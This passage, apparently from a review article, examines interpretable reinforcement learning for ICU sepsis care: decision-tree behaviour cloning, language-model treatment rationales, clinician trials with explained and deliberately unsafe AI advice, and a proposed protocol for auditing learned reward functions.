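Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, fit decision trees to clinicians' choices. In the simplest version of their method, the new policy gives each patient the most common treatment among similar patients, with no reward-based training. In 11,482 sepsis patients, a single tree predicted the clinicians' choices with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.881 for a recurrent neural network. In 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, their best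 combination of trees reached 0.949, compared with 0.918 for the network.

These trees show which patients receive which treatment, but not what the clinicians were trying to achieve. A habit and a well-founded decision look the same if they are equally common. Matsson and colleagues argue that their policies at least stay close enough to current care for researchers to evaluate them. Their sepsis results show how badly evaluation can fail when policies stray further from current care. These results are averaged over 50 random splits of the data, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death.

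| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment had the highest estimated value, so a doctor who saw only these values would choose it. But that estimate was based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients.

### Attention weights and written rationales

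*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of explanation. The network assigns an attention weight to each of 30 patient features, and a language model writes a reason for the chosen treatment. In one published example, the written reason for giving vasopressors was persistent low blood pressure and raised lactate.

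The reward is easy to read. It deducts 1 if the patient dies within 48 hours and adds 0.3 for a mean arterial pressure above 65, 0.3 for an oxygen saturation above 94% and 0.2 for a lactate below 2. A doctor might object that it doesn't penalize high doses, so a pressure of 66 on the maximum dose of norepinephrine earns as much as the same pressure without drugs.

But the reward doesn't always determine the treatment. Two classifiers also predict the treatment from the patient's data, and if either predicts fluids or vasopressors with enough confidence, its prediction overrides the policy. The combined system matched the recorded treatment 83% of the time, compared with 80% for the policy alone.

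The language model receives the patient's condition, the treatment already chosen and passages from a sepsis knowledge base. It can write an equally fluent rationale whether the policy or a classifier chose the treatment. Kumar and colleagues call the rationales clinically sound and print two of them, but they report no clinician ratings and no measure of fidelity. A simple check would be to give the language model the wrong treatment for a patient. If its rationale were just as convincing, the rationales would not help clinicians spot bad advice.

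The rationales can also leave out something a doctor would want to know. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict treatments and ranked its inputs by importance. Neither printed rationale mentions ethnicity, which ranked sixth, ahead of systolic blood pressure. The attention weights wouldn't fully explain ethnicity's role either, because a large weight on a feature doesn't show whether the feature made a treatment more or less likely.

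### What clinicians did with explained advice

Experiments with clinicians can test separately whether an explanation improves doctors' opinion of the advice and whether it improves their decisions. People often confuse these two effects.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. Treatment advice came from a retrained copy of Komorowski and colleagues' sepsis model, which sorts patients into 750 states. Each clinician made one decision without advice, one with advice alone, one with a chart of the features that defined the patient's state, and one with a ranking of alternative treatments.

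Compared with plain advice, the feature chart raised the advice's rated usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and clinicians rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Their decisions hardly changed. They chose the recommended combination about 42% of the time when given advice, with or without an explanation, and 33% of the time without advice. With 24 decisions per condition, the gap between 42% and 33% is about two decisions. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so growing familiarity with the tool may have affected the ratings.

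The think-aloud recordings are more informative than these averages. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two always accepted at least part of it. Three either followed it completely or set it aside. The largest group, twelve clinicians, negotiated with it, for example by accepting the fluids but postponing the vasopressor. An agreement rate doesn't measure this partial acceptance, and nobody knows how well the resulting plans would work.

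One clinician rejected the advice after seeing the feature chart because a low blood urea nitrogen seemed a strange reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors. The clinician had misread the chart, which showed only why the program had put the patient in a particular state, not why it recommended fluids in that state.

These cases had no known correct answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether decisions improved. A larger experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), has the same limitation. In it, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluids and vasopressors for 16 patients. Some cases came with other doctors' doses, some with AI advice alone, and some with AI advice and a list of important features.

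AI advice without explanations shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour from the doses doctors chose without help, and advice with explanations shifted them by 85 ml per hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely, so a developer would learn little about the explanations' effect from the ratings.

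### Planted unsafe advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI advice to measure whether physicians would catch them. The 38 physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a member of the research team playing the nurse. The researchers wrote all the AI advice themselves. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones with extreme doses, which gave 228 trials.

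The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152), so roughly four in ten of the recommendations they said they would stop were safe. The published figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. Less extreme errors would probably be harder to catch.

Festor and colleagues also measured how much of the gap between their initial dose and the advised dose each doctor closed. This share didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The same degree of influence can still do more harm when the advice is extreme, because the dose changes more. A doctor who starts at 0.10 and moves a tenth of the way towards the advice would give 0.11 if advised 0.20, but 0.15 if advised 0.60.

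The display always included four explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. Eye-tracking gives some indirect evidence. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed 19 physicians, apparently the half of the same group whose eye-tracking glasses had worked. The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704. Almost all of the increase went to the recommendation. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference.

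Doctors did not see the reward function in any of these experiments. The results are therefore evidence about explaining advice at the bedside, but not about whether clinicians can spot a wrong goal in a reward function they are shown.

### The dispute over explanations as a safeguard

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods can't justify individual decisions. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model, but not whether the model detected disease there or something irrelevant. The doctor has to guess, and may assume the model relied on the same features a doctor would have. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thoroughly validating a model's performance instead, but accepted that explanations can help developers find faults across many cases.

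Doctors could use explanations to catch faulty advice. If a recommendation rests on a lactate value that the doctor knows to be a laboratory error, seeing the reason should help the doctor reject it. Nagendran and colleagues describe this as the theory of how explanations protect against unsafe advice, but their eye-tracking study found no sign that it worked.

Their 2023 article also reviews mixed evidence from other specialties. In a study of psychiatric medication, explanations didn't protect doctors from deliberately poor advice. In a study of chest X-rays, explanations improved the accuracy of non-specialists but not of specialists. Explanations may therefore help people who lack the expertise to judge the advice directly, but this doesn't show that they help intensivists.

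Supporters of readable models, such as Rudin, would avoid the doubt about fidelity by not using an opaque model. But a fully readable policy can still serve a bad goal, as regions 17 and 18 show.

The strongest reason to keep examining these models is that treatment recommendations are much harder to validate than diagnoses. Researchers can compare a diagnosis with a biopsy, but old records don't show what would have happened under a different treatment. An estimate that ranks random care first can't replace that missing evidence. Until a trial is possible, inspecting the reward is one of the few ways to find out what a policy is optimized for. This fits the distinction Ghassemi and colleagues draw, because it is a way to audit the whole system, not to justify one dose for one patient.

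### A protocol for reviewing a learned reward

Existing reviews fall short of such an audit. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez consulted one intensivist about one trained reward, and the clinicians who checked the sepsis grades read discharge summaries but did not judge the reward. A stricter review could combine blinded comparisons with planted errors. The numbers below are starting points, not established standards.

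1. **Train the reward ten times.** Use new random starting points for five runs and new samples of patients for the other five. Keep the exact version that will train the policy, including any rescaling or cut-offs, and set the pass marks before anyone sees the results.

2. **Have clinicians rank pairs of patients.** Recruit at least six clinicians from two or more hospitals who had no part in the design. Give each of them the same 100 pairs of complete patient courses as ordinary charts, and ask which patient had the better course. Hide the rewards. The patients in each pair should start in a similar condition, because shaping can change how a reward ranks courses that start differently. In most pairs both patients should survive or both should die, since otherwise the outcome makes the choice too easy. Repeat ten pairs to check each reviewer's consistency.

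3. **Compare the reward with the reviewers.** Add up the rewards for each course and count how often the higher total goes to the patient that the reviewer preferred. Agreement between reviewers is the benchmark. If two reviewers typically agree on 75 pairs and the reward agrees with a reviewer on 73, it does about as well as a colleague. Agreement on 55 would be close to guessing. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 9 pairs either way, so small differences mean little. Do this for all ten versions of the reward.

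4. **Plant errors in the reward.** Make six faulty copies. One might reward rising lactate, another might ignore urine output, and a third might make a long recovery cost more than death. Generate an explanation from each copy with the usual method. Editing the text of a correct explanation would test only whether reviewers read carefully, not whether the method reveals faults. Mix the faulty copies with six intact ones and don't tell reviewers how many are faulty.

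5. **Test whether the explanation helps.** For half of the copies, give each reviewer the explanation along with some sample patients and their rewards. For the other half, give only the patients and rewards, and vary which half gets explanations from reviewer to reviewer. Count both the faulty copies they catch and the intact copies they reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The explanation helps if reviewers catch more faults with it without rejecting more intact copies.

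6. **Check objections against the other training runs.** If reviewers object to the value placed on creatinine, see whether it recurs in the other nine versions. A fault that recurs probably comes from the data or the design. One that appears in a single run shows that the reward is unstable, which is also a reason not to use it.

7. **Vary the reward and retrain the policy.** Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, show why this matters. They trained 69,120 models to choose ventilator settings for patients with covid-19, using six different balances between short-term and final rewards. Of the 17,182 policies that did well at first, 44% proved suboptimal when the balance used to score them changed. Reviewers should examine the patients whose recommended treatment changes most, along with the states in which the policy earns the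 most reward. Training can steer a policy towards faults that rarely affect the patients in the records.

A reward function that passes this review could then be used to train a policy that runs during normal care without showing clinicians its advice. Reviewers would examine the cases in which the clinicians' decisions differed from that advice.
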